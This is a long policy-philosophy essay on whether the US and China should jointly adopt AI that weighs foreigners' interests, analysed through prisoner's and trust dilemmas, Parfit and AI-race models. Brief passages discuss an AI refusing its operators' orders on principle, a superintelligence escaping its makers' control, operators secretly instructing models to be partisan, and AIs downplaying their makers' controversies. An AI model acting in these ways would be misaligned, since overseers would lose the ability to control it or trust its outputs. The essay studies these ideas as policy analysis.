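# Should rival states jointly commit to AI that weighs everyone's interests? The collective-action case

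## What it means for a state's AI to weigh everyone's interests

Universalist AI gives weight to the interests of everyone its choices affect, whatever their nationality. Partisan AI gives weight only, or far more, to the interests of one state and its people. States that compete over AI could agree to a universalist norm, a rule that they build and use only systems that are universalist to some stated degree. A government exists to look after its own people, so it has no evident reason to want AI that sometimes gives up a gain at home for the sake of foreigners. Defenders of the norm reply that each rival would do better, even counting only its own people's gains and losses, if all of them accepted the norm together (joint adoption). A state that accepted it while the others did not (unilateral adoption) would probably lose by it. Social scientists call this kind of problem a collective-action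 problem.

In late 2026 the rivals are chiefly the United States and China. American developers lead, though observers disagree about how secure their lead is. The best public American model scores 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which puts the gap at up to nine months. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology*, quote a scholar who calls the lead "narrow and fragile". Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, expect the first state to build AI that can replace human thought on most economic and military tasks to gain markets, influence over standards and perhaps military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan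 Trap*, examine a stronger assumption, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at almost every mental task) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that, it would have to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, because he expects nuclear-armed states to remain vulnerable to one another whatever AI they own. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, adds that mistaken beliefs can be dangerous too, because a government that fears a disarming strike may attack to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) names the Taiwan Strait as a likely place for such a war.

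### The weight on outsiders

The weight on outsiders, w, measures how universalist an AI is. It is how much the AI counts a gain to foreigners relative to an equal gain at home. At w = 0 foreigners do not count, and at w = 1 they count as much as citizens.

Suppose a state's AI must choose between two options. Option X gains 3 at home and loses 5 abroad. Option Y gains 2 at home and 2 abroad. The AI scores each option by adding the home figure to w times the foreign figure, so X scores 3 − 5w and Y scores 2 + 2w. A fully partisan AI (w = 0) picks X, by 3 to 2. Y scores higher once w exceeds 1/7, or about 0.14.

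The threshold is low because moving from X to Y leaves the home side worse off by only 1 and outsiders better off by 7, and the threshold is the first figure divided by the second. An AI with w = 0.2 still values a citizen's gain five times as highly as a foreigner's, yet it makes the same choice here as an AI with w = 1. The AI needs a larger w to choose Y when the home side's loss is closer in size to the outsiders' gain. If X harmed outsiders by 1 instead of 5, the AI would choose Y only at a w above 1/3. If X instead brought the home side 6 rather than 3, it would choose Y only at a w above 4/7.

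There is therefore no sharp line between partisan and universalist systems. An AI with w = 0.1 gives foreigners some weight and still picks X, so a norm has to specify how much weight they should get. The arithmetic also assumes a common scale for gains and losses in different countries, and no such scale is readily available.

### How strong a norm

Rival states could write the norm in at least three strengths:

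- Equal weight for all. The AI works at w = 1, and nationality makes no difference to its choices.
- Some weight for outsiders. The AI may favour its own side, but w must not fall below an agreed floor.
- Loyalty within limits. The AI serves its own state and may otherwise ignore outsiders, but it must never do them serious harm.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, contains a closely related idea of loyalty within limits. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies that law to AI systems that act for a user. Part of an agent's loyalty is that all the benefits of its actions go to the person it acts for, and the paper concludes that developers should train AI agents to be loyal except where loyalty would break the law. A foreign ministry could probably recognise a version of this norm with a state in place of the user and a ban on serious harm abroad in place of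 domestic law.

A ban on serious harm is the mildest version in everyday matters, because a loyal AI may still pass over any benefit to foreigners, however large, for the smallest gain at home. In some cases, though, it is stricter than equal weight. If we add an option Z that brings a gain of 10 at home and a loss of 5 abroad, an AI that weighs everyone equally prefers Z to Y, since the totals are 5 and 4. But if a loss of 5 counts as serious, the ban rules Z out, however large the gain at home. Much depends on where the states set the threshold. If harm became serious only at a loss of 6, a loyal AI could pick X in the original example without breaking the rule.

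### Where the norm would apply

States could apply the norm to the values a developer trains into a model, to the rules on its use, or to the sharing of its gains.

Developers already write down the values they want their AI to have, but these mostly concern loyalties other than national ones. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, quote the constitution that the American company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, under which Claude should not "privilege Anthropic's interests" in deciding how to help users. They also find that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow written rules, includes a rule that an assistant's responses should put humanity's wellbeing ahead of the assistant's own interests. Despite its universalist wording, this rule only ranks people above the assistant. It leaves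 w open because an AI could follow it and still rank one nation's people above another's.

Rules on use bind the officials and companies that operate a system, and they matter because an operator can make an even-handed model partisan with a few lines of instruction. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a platform company that tells the AI agent it provides to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. A company may keep such an instruction secret from the user. A defence ministry could likewise secretly instruct a model to favour people of certain nationalities, and the model's training might offer little protection.

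A state can share the gains from its AI even if the AI is wholly partisan. The AI could produce new medicines or wealth, and its owner could then share some of these with others. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, China's president, has offered to help developing countries build up their AI. But sharing afterwards cannot make up for every choice the AI makes. If it picks X, the home state gains 3 and outsiders lose 5, so outsiders would still be down 2 even if the state gave them its entire gain.

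### How it differs from a pause and from human command

Unlike an agreement to pause, a universalist norm doesn't limit how fast a state develops AI or how capable that AI becomes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the kinds of measures people mean by slowing down, such as limits on computing power or on using AI to automate AI research. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A state might observe a pause and then build an AI with w = 0, or develop at full speed and build one with w = 1.

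Fear of the rival still connects the two proposals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, above all China. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and replies that the American lead is already clear, and that anxiety keeps any lead from seeming large enough. Part of that anxiety is presumably about what China would do with superior AI. A norm that settled whom the winner's AI would serve could reduce that anxiety, and some models of the race formalize this link.

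Keeping humans in command of AI is also different from requiring that everyone's interests be weighed. According to the US Treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reproduces a passage from the Chinese state news agency reporting that Xi asked for AI to remain "under human control". Such a rule establishes who decides but not whose losses that person must count, so a general who gives foreigners no weight could order option X just as readily as a machine could select it.

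The two aims can also conflict, because an AI that gave real weight to outsiders' interests would sometimes have to refuse an order. Katzke and Futerman accept something similar for domestic reasons. They worry that whoever controls a superintelligence could seize power at home, and they hold that the superintelligence would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. A government that has just promised to keep humans in charge may not welcome an AI that can refuse its orders.

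### Two games

Whether a state adopts the norm depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and game theory can model such choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it may still be bad for every player.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed it at the research organisation RAND in 1950, as Abraham and colleagues recount, and Albert Tucker later gave it its name. In the usual story the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. For two states, A and B, the payoffs might be these, with A's first in each cell:

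| Prisoner's dilemma | B adopts the norm | B stays partisan |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the norm | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A stays partisan | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts the norm, A gets 3 by adopting it and 5 by staying partisan. If B stays partisan, A gets 0 by adopting and 1 by staying partisan. Staying partisan is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to stay partisan and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they adopted the norm. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the customary names for the four payoffs: 5 is the temptation, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. International relations scholars have long called a version of this the security dilemma. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises it, each state has a reason to arm whatever the others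 do, mutual restraint would benefit them all, and no higher authority exists to enforce an agreement.

In a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game or stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Two changes to the table are enough to produce one. Joint adoption now brings 4 and staying partisan alone brings 3:

| Trust dilemma | B adopts the norm | B stays partisan |
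|---|---|---|
| A adopts the norm | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A stays partisan | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The reward now exceeds the temptation, so A wants to adopt the norm if B does, but it still wants to stay partisan if B stays partisan. This creates two Nash equilibria, one good and one bad, and A's choice depends on the probability q that it assigns to B adopting. Adopting gives A an average payoff of 4q, while staying partisan gives it 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so adopting is better when q exceeds 1/2. This threshold depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so even a slim chance of cooperation would make restraint the better choice.

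Confidence in the rival has no such effect in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the first table, A's expected payoff from adopting is 1 + q lower than from staying partisan, so the surer A is that B will adopt, the more it expects to gain by exploiting B.

Researchers who study the AI race disagree about which game it resembles. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which growth would be highest if both sides cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, because racing risks war, loss of control and the collapse of democratic checks even for the state that wins. Abraham and colleagues say it could be either, depending on whether the reward for winning outweighs the shared risk of rushing.

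But all of them describe a choice about whether to race, and a choice about whom the AI serves may have different payoffs. A state that breaks a universalist norm may end up with a perfectly obedient machine that serves it alone, whereas one that breaks a pause may lose control of what it builds, so the temptation to break the norm is harder to dismiss. Katzke and Futerman's reasons for expecting a trust dilemma therefore apply only partly here.

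### The case in four premises

Suppose two equally powerful states each own an AI that faces the choice between X and Y once, and each state counts only its own people's gains and losses. If both AIs are partisan, each state gains 3 from its own AI and loses 5 to its rival's, for a total of −2. If both AIs have a w above 1/7, each state gains 2 from its own AI and 2 from its rival's, for a total of 4. If only one state stays partisan, it gets 5 and its universalist rival gets −3. These payoffs (5, 4, −2, −3) are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma.

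Each government in this example has its AI give weight to foreigners in return for the other's AI sparing its own citizens. Neither cares about foreigners for their own sake. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that restraint in building superintelligence does not require states to adopt the perspective of humanity.

The case for the norm rests on four premises:

1. Partiality harms all. When every rival uses partisan AI, each suffers losses that the others' systems impose on it.
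2. Joint adoption benefits each. Every rival, by its own lights, would be better off if all of them adopted the norm than if none did.
3. No state will adopt alone. A state that did so would bear the costs of the norm while its rivals kept the advantages of partisan AI.
4. A commitment could be checked and kept. This calls for verification, the means by which one party finds out whether another keeps an agreement, and for enforcement, which is whatever makes breaking the agreement cost more than it gains.

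If all four hold, rival states have a self-interested reason to commit jointly. Each is open to challenge. For instance, whether joint adoption benefits every rival depends on the balance of power. Suppose the weaker state's AI faces the choice between X and Y only f times for every time the stronger state's AI does. The stronger state then ends at 3 − 5f if both are partisan and at 2 + 2f if both adopt, so it gains from joint adoption only if f is greater than 1/7, and a state far enough ahead would do better if both were partisan. No one knows how a lead of some months in model quality translates into f.

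Self-interest also supports a narrower commitment than weighing everyone's interests. The United States has a reason to want Chinese AI to give weight to Americans' interests, and to have its own AI give weight to Chinese people's interests in return. Neither country has the same reason to include countries that have no powerful AI to bargain with, although The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that the contest between the two already affects supply chains and countries around the world.

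Many sceptics would agree that no state will adopt AI that weighs everyone's interests on its own, but the motive that keeps a state from going first may also tempt it to cheat later. A joint commitment therefore depends heavily on verification and enforcement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would have to pry into a state's military and economic secrets. Washington and Beijing's arrangements so far are much more modest. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. One former American official, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition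 tests room*, thought those results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

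## The argument that loyalty to one's own can defeat itself

The case so far assumes that each government counts only its own people's gains and losses. Many governments would call this a duty rather than a preference, and would say that a universalist AI breaches it even if their people gained from the bargain. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this kind of loyalty can fail by its own standard. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), he asked whether people could ever have a moral duty to act in ways that set back their own moral aims. He answered at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and applied the argument to governments as well as parents.

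### Two parents

Two parents who cannot communicate each have a choice. Each can give their own child a benefit of 1 or the other's child a benefit of 2. (Parfit's own version has no figures and says only that the other's child would gain somewhat more.) The first number in each cell is what A's child receives:

| Parents' case | B helps A's child | B helps own child |
|---|---|---|
| A helps B's child | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
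| A helps own child | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A parent who helps their own child adds 1 to what that child gets, whatever the other parent does. If both parents do this, each child gets 1, whereas each child would get 2 if both parents helped the other's child. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, although neither parent is selfish.

Parfit calls a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each will achieve the aims it sets them less well than if none had followed it. The failure is direct because it comes from doing what the theory requires, not from botched attempts or the side effects of caring about it. It is collective because no parent does worse by being loyal alone. It also depends on the parents having different aims. If both had cared equally about both children, each would have helped the other's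 child and avoided the problem.

Pure self-interest defeats itself in the same way in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Parfit doesn't count this against the theory, because he regards self-interest as a theory of what is rational for one person at a time. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, compares someone who holds that theory to a sports coach, who never promises that her advice will work as well if the other team follows it too. Parfit sees morality, however, as a collective code for how all of us should act. He therefore concludes that ordinary morality, which gives people special duties to their children, clients and fellow citizens, needs revision wherever it defeats itself.

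### Two governments

Parfit extends the prisoner's dilemma from selfish people to loyal representatives by having lawyers choose for the two suspects. If both lawyers put their own clients first, both clients will confess and serve longer sentences than if both had stayed silent. He says the problem comes from giving priority, whether to oneself or to others. He adds that most governments believe they ought to give priority to their own citizens, and that there are several ways in which all their citizens may be worse off if all governments do so.

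The parents' table therefore also applies to two governments. Suppose each state's AI has time either to repair a small fault in its own state's power grid, worth 1 to its citizens, or to help repair a serious fault in the rival's grid, worth 2 to the rival's citizens. If both AIs are partisan, each population gets 1, but each would get 2 if both AIs helped the rival. A government cannot reject a universalist norm just by citing its duty to its citizens, because when both governments act on that duty, both populations are worse off than they would be under the norm.

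Parfit thought that true two-party dilemmas were rare, because they require that neither party's choice affect the other's. He allowed that secret weapons research in the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union might qualify. Deployment was more doubtful, since each side could see what the other was doing and restraint now might bring restraint later. A model's loyalties are presumably easier to hide than a missile, so AI may come closer to meeting Parfit's condition, but rivals who deal with each other for years can still influence each other's later choices.

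### Treaties and changed aims

Parfit divides solutions to such dilemmas into political and psychological ones. Political solutions change the situation. A state can make the selfish choice impossible, as with taxes that nobody can escape, or it can use rewards or penalties. Psychological solutions change the people, as when an army drills its soldiers into automatic obedience. The most important psychological solutions are moral, because they could work in any dilemma. People might become trustworthy, or unwilling to benefit from others' efforts without doing their share. They might do only what they could rationally want everyone to do, as Kant proposed, or become more altruistic.

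A treaty with penalties is a political solution. In the table, a government gains 1 for its citizens by staying loyal, whatever the other does, so a penalty worth more than 1 would make helping the better choice for both governments. If the threat works, neither government incurs the penalty. But someone must be able to enforce it, and Parfit thought that nations would struggle to solve their dilemmas without a world government, giving the spread of nuclear weapons as his example.

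A universalist AI resembles the altruistic solution because it changes aims without changing incentives. An AI that gives outsiders a weight of w values the repair at home at 1 and the repair abroad at 2w, so it helps the rival's citizens when w exceeds 1/2, even without the threat of a penalty. Parfit remarked that situations are often easier to change than people, but developers can at least try to train the aims they want into an AI.

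But Parfit's altruists change themselves, whereas a government that builds a universalist AI changes only the AI. Choosing which AI to build is therefore still a prisoner's dilemma, and a government that cares only about its own citizens will prefer the partisan one. Universalist AI would solve the problem only if something also led both governments to build it.

### Promising and keeping the promise

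Parfit argues that if the two parents could talk, ordinary morality would lead each of them to promise to help the other's child on condition that the other promised the same. Making this promise would be the best thing a parent could do for their own child, because the other parent's help would depend on it. A government could use the same reasoning to defend signing a universalist norm as an act of loyalty to its citizens.

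Keeping the promise is harder to defend on those grounds. If B is going to comply, A's citizens get 2 if A keeps its word and 3 if A cheats. Parfit relies here on trustworthiness as a moral motive. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify keeping the promise by appealing to self-interest.

In *Morality and Advantage* (1967), Gauthier called it a truism that we should all expect to be worse off if people replaced morality with prudence, even of the most enlightened kind. Morality must therefore bring advantages that prudence cannot. According to course notes titled *3 Models Discussion Morality and Advantage*, he concluded at the time that the question "Why should I be moral?" had no satisfactory answer, and later proposed a theory of "constrained maximization" to explain why people should keep their agreements.

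Parfit (2001) summarises Gauthier's argument for keeping such promises. Purely prudent people would intend to break a promise whenever doing so benefited them. Others would know this and exclude them from beneficial agreements, so purely prudent people would do better to be trustworthy.

This argument suits governments that distrust appeals to conscience. In the table, a state that cheats gains 1 now but loses 1, the difference between 2 and 1, each time it is shut out of a similar agreement later, so the prospect of losing two such agreements outweighs the temptation. The argument assumes, though, that others can tell a trustworthy state from one that is pretending, and that there will be later agreements worth joining. A state that expected superintelligence to settle the contest for good might not care about later agreements. A state may also benefit from a reputation for keeping promises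 when it signs, yet still lose by keeping this one when the time comes. As Parfit notes, a party can sometimes break its word in secret, or gain more by breaking it than it loses through a damaged reputation.

### What a party owes when others may not comply

Parfit revises ordinary morality for cases where loyalty defeats itself. In these cases, everyone should ideally do whatever better achieves each person's aims. Parents should help each other's children, and governments should stop putting their own citizens first. This principle assumes that everyone complies, so he adds other principles for when some people will not.

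The threshold k is the smallest number of contributors at which even the contributors' own people do better than if nobody had contributed. Each party ought to contribute if it believes there will be at least k contributors.

Suppose five states can each either keep a benefit of 1 for their own citizens or create a benefit of 2 shared equally among all five populations, giving each 0.4. If no state contributes, each population has 1. If all do, each has 2. If only two contribute, their citizens get 0.8, less than if nobody had contributed. If three contribute, their citizens get 1.2, so k, the smallest number of contributors whose own citizens end up better off, is 3. A state therefore ought to contribute if it expects two others to do so, but has no such duty if it expects only one other to.

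Even above the threshold, each contributor could do better for its own citizens by leaving. If one of three contributors withdrew, its citizens would have 1.8 instead of 1.2. Parfit accepts this, which is why he thinks love of one's own isn't enough and a moral requirement is necessary. He defends the requirement by arguing that the contributors together do better for all their people, and that a party that holds out benefits its own people at the expense of the contributors' people.

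With only two rivals, k is 2. Neither state then has a duty to adopt the norm unless it believes the other will too, so Parfit's argument doesn't require either state to go first and bear the disadvantages alone. Whether a government has this duty depends on its evidence about what its rival will do.

### Whether governments have a mandate

In one respect the argument applies more easily to governments than to parents. Parfit imagines two parents with four children each, all in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Loving parents would probably save two children between them when they could have saved six. Parfit accepts this as a consequence of parental love, which he thinks is worth keeping. He sees less reason for governments to have a fixed disposition to favor their own citizens. He thinks they should be able to stop giving those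 citizens priority when doing so would be better for all of them.

A government, however, acts for adults who have their own views about what it may give away. Adams observes that a lawyer's duty to advance a client's interests rests largely on a deeper duty to be faithful to the client, and that the lawyer must also respect the client's autonomy. Good results alone may not satisfy either duty. If governments owe citizens similar duties, a secret deal to make the national AI less loyal could wrong citizens even if it made them richer.

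Adams himself supplies the best reply for an open agreement. When everyone benefits more from cooperation than from unrestrained competition, he writes, "none can reasonably feel betrayed by their special protectors". On these grounds, a government could claim a mandate to give up a benefit of 1 in return for a benefit of 2, but not to give up the 1 for nothing. The mandate would also have to cover keeping the agreement when cheating would benefit the government's own citizens, and the government would be wise to tell them so before it signed.

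It is harder for everyone to gain from an agreement when the parties are countries. The parent in the table has one child, while a government has millions of citizens whose interests differ. If an agreement raises a country's total from 1 to 2, some of its people might still lose their jobs or some protection, and they might well feel betrayed. Strictly, loyalty to citizens defeats itself only if each of them would gain from the agreement. A government could compensate the losers, but otherwise it needs some further principle for trading one citizen's interests against another's. Adams suspects that in most cases where people plausibly put their own first, not everyone would benefit if they stopped.

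### How much impartiality the argument supports

Parfit's argument doesn't go far enough to support AI with w = 1. He describes a simpler theory, on which each person always does whatever best achieves everyone's aims taken together, and says his argument does not establish it. Some people would lose if everyone followed this theory. Most of us would be worse off if nobody helped strangers in distress, but the rich and powerful, who have bodyguards and attendants, might not be.

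Similarly, a state far enough ahead of its rival may do better if both AIs are partisan. Suppose that A's AI gets ten chances to choose between giving its own citizens 1 and giving the other side's citizens 2, while B's AI gets four. If both AIs always help the other side, the total doubles from 14 to 28, but A's citizens drop from 10 to 8. Two AIs with w = 1 would choose this outcome. Parfit's revised principles do not require it, because A's citizens are better off when both AIs are loyal to their own side.

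The argument therefore supports an agreement among states that keep favouring their own except where dropping that preference benefits them all. An AI built for such an agreement could have a w well below 1. It could even be partisan by default and follow a list of exceptions the states had negotiated.

Equal weight does have one practical advantage when rivals are evenly matched, which is that it is a simple rule that loses nothing. Suppose the repair abroad were worth 1.5 instead of 2. Both populations would still gain if each AI helped the other side, but an AI with w = 0.6 would value the foreign repair at only 0.9 and stay at home. With w = 1, it would help abroad whenever both sides stood to gain from the exchange, and nobody would have to list those cases in advance. If the rivals are unequal, the stronger one may have to give something up for this simplicity.

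### Must morality work when everyone follows it?

Parfit's argument rests on the premise that an acceptable morality cannot be directly collectively self-defeating. Budolfson (2024) denies this premise in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*. One of his cases comes from *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, a collection edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024). A thousand people sit in isolation booths, and each chooses A or B. If all choose A, each gets 99 units of good. If all choose B, each gets 100. If they split, those who chose A get 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000.

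Budolfson thinks that each person ought to choose A, even though everyone knows they would all be better off if they all chose B. The numbers support his view, because if the other 999 will all make the same choice, B is the better bet only for someone who is more than 99.9 per cent confident that the others will choose B. In a more dramatic case, aliens will destroy the Earth in a year if even one family refuses to cooperate, and until then they will make life miserable for the families that cooperate. With a billion families choosing, some will refuse, and he thinks it would be wrong to sacrifice one's own family for nothing.

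He concludes that asking "But what if everyone did that?" cannot settle what any one person must do. If people must cut their emissions, for instance, it has to be for another reason, such as the harm the emissions do. On this view, a government that builds partisan AI does not act wrongly just because universal partisanship is worse for everyone.

One reply uses Parfit's definition, which distinguishes a theory that steers people away from the best outcome from one that merely fails to steer them towards it. If everyone in the booths chose B, they would all be following a theory that required them to do the most good, so on his definition that theory does not defeat itself. Budolfson answers that a theory has to guide people before they choose, and that at that point it would direct each of them to choose A.

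A better reply is that Parfit's principles for imperfect compliance already agree with Budolfson about the booths. There k is 1,000, since a single A would ruin everyone who chose B. Nobody has reason to expect all 1,000 people to choose B, so nobody has a duty to choose it. Budolfson's cases also depend on people being unable to talk to one another or too numerous to rely on one another. Two governments can negotiate, and a credible agreement might give each the confidence that the people in the booths lack. Still, his cases show that the harm of universal partisanship does not by itself oblige either government to act.

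Adams questions the premise on other grounds. He calls it "implausibly romantic" to judge a moral theory by what would happen if everyone followed it perfectly, since nobody expects everyone to do so. He also doubts that loyalty is mainly about producing good results. A doctor may owe the best care to the patient in front of her, even if she foresees that providing it will leave her unable to afford equipment that would help later patients more. If her duty is to do right by each patient, a worse overall outcome does not show that she has failed in it.

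The point about the doctor seems weaker when applied to governments. A parent may want to be the one who cares for their child, but few citizens would care whether a domestic or a foreign AI repaired their power grid. Parfit also replies more generally that if it did not matter whether people achieved their moral aims, those aims would be like pointless rules that only tested obedience.

Adams also argues, following the philosopher Arthur Kuflik, that ordinary morality already contains Parfit's revisions. It condemns people who take advantage of others' restraint, and it calls on fishermen who are emptying the sea to agree on limits. Adams reports that Parfit accepted this point. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, defends the revisions against the charge that they are ad hoc, but adds that if critics like Kuflik are right, the revisions are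 unnecessary. States can decide whether to agree without settling this question, because either way loyalty to their own citizens permits the agreement, and may require it.

Adams's complaint about romantic tests is harder to dismiss, but he also offers a more realistic test. He says it might be a serious criticism of a moral code if publicly adopting it led to worse results, judged by the code's own concerns, than adopting an alternative that people really could adopt. Governments could compare national loyalty with a universalist norm in this way, provided they judged the norm by the compliance they could actually expect, allowing for cheating.

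## Would rival states gain from a joint commitment?

To judge a universalist norm by the compliance they could realistically expect, governments would have to estimate what each side would gain by keeping it and by breaking it. Game theorists have mostly studied a related choice, whether to race towards powerful AI or hold back. In their models, a state cooperates by developing AI more slowly or more safely, so a state that carefully builds a wholly partisan AI counts as cooperative. Their results are still relevant to the norm because the rivals would be weighing the same reward and many of the same fears.

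Both states would gain from a joint commitment in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, although only a prisoner's dilemma would tempt them to cheat on a partner that complied. If one state prefers supremacy to any shared outcome, however, it has no reason to sign.

### A prize and a shared risk

Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries, exactly one of which will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from safety. The country that builds AGI first gets A. The other gets a smaller amount, B, because it can still adopt the technology later. The winner's advantage, W, is the difference between A and B, or how much better off a country is if it safely builds AGI first than if its rival does.

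Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, which is below 1/2. If either accelerates, both face expected harm c from misuse, loss of control or war.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1 − x, a gain worth (1/2 − x)W, at a cost of c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma, which the paper calls a coordination game. Once the rival has accelerated, a country bears the cost c whatever it does, so it always does better to accelerate too.

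Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. W is then 8, and accelerating alone is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 before the cost. The payoffs to one country are:

| What the countries do | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 2.6 | 0.6 |

At c = 1 the country prefers to accelerate whatever its rival does, but at c = 3 it prefers to hold back if its rival does too. Even then, holding back is the better choice only if it believes the chance that its rival will hold back exceeds 2.4/3, or 80 per cent. A trust dilemma can therefore be nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

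Both countries also have to agree on how serious the danger is. If one government puts c at 1 and the other at 3, the first will accelerate regardless, and the second, knowing this, will accelerate too. The model also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. If it added more than 2.4 to the expected cost, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Governments can revise their plans as development goes on, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and until it arrives both countries collect interim returns from lesser advances. Suppose each country has to choose one pace for the whole race, and c is 1. Joint restraint is then stable if its return per round exceeds the return from accelerating alone by a large enough margin. That margin is about 0.16 at p = 0.9, when AGI takes ten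 rounds to arrive on average, and 1.4 at p = 0.5.

The threat of punishment can also sustain restraint. If both countries would respond to any breach by accelerating permanently, restraint can last even when cheating would bring a short-term gain, provided that both do better in each round under joint restraint than under joint acceleration and that AGI is far enough away. Either way, restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI comes closer.

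Root, also writing for RAND, is less hopeful about repeated play. In his model of mutual sabotage, repeated play, destabilising "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first each make competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when he adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time. Like Abraham and colleagues, he therefore relies on shared danger to make restraint attractive.

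### A prize that endangers the winner

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is too dangerous even on the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those assumptions are that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, racing threatens the state that races in three ways.

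A race to superintelligence could lead to war between great powers. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres or chip factories while it still could, hoping to keep the war limited. The leading state would be safe from such an attack if its rival did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. It would also be safe if it could hide how close it was, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres, or if the rival expected to win, which implies a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Protecting the leading model from theft would give the rival more reason to attack, but the lead would be worth little if the rival could steal the model.

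A racing state might also lose control of what it builds. An AI that could defeat every other military would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control. It could give its owner a decisive lead only if it improved too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

The last danger is a seizure of power at home. This could happen even if the superintelligence stays under human control, because the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would be as dominant within the country as the state was abroad. Katzke and Futerman direct this point at Americans who want to race in order to protect democracy from China.

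In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will. They infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does and contradict their text.)

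That conclusion depends heavily on joint restraint being worth 10. If it were worth 3, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident. They also give an example of a state that would rationally build a superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington regards Chinese supremacy as no better than extinction, it will build one. A treaty would change that decision only if it lowered Washington's estimate of the chance that China would build one to below 10 per cent.

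### How likely disaster has to be

The August 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%", because the first state to build an obedient superintelligence wins outright and nobody can retaliate. The essay responds with a model in which each side either builds or pauses.

On a scale where winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing is worth −1 and a joint pause is worth 0. An AI that escapes control is worth −C to each state. If the rival pauses, a state that builds has an expected payoff of (1 − r) − rC, where r is the chance that it loses control of its AI. This payoff is negative when r is greater than 1/(1 + C), so the state would then do better by pausing too.

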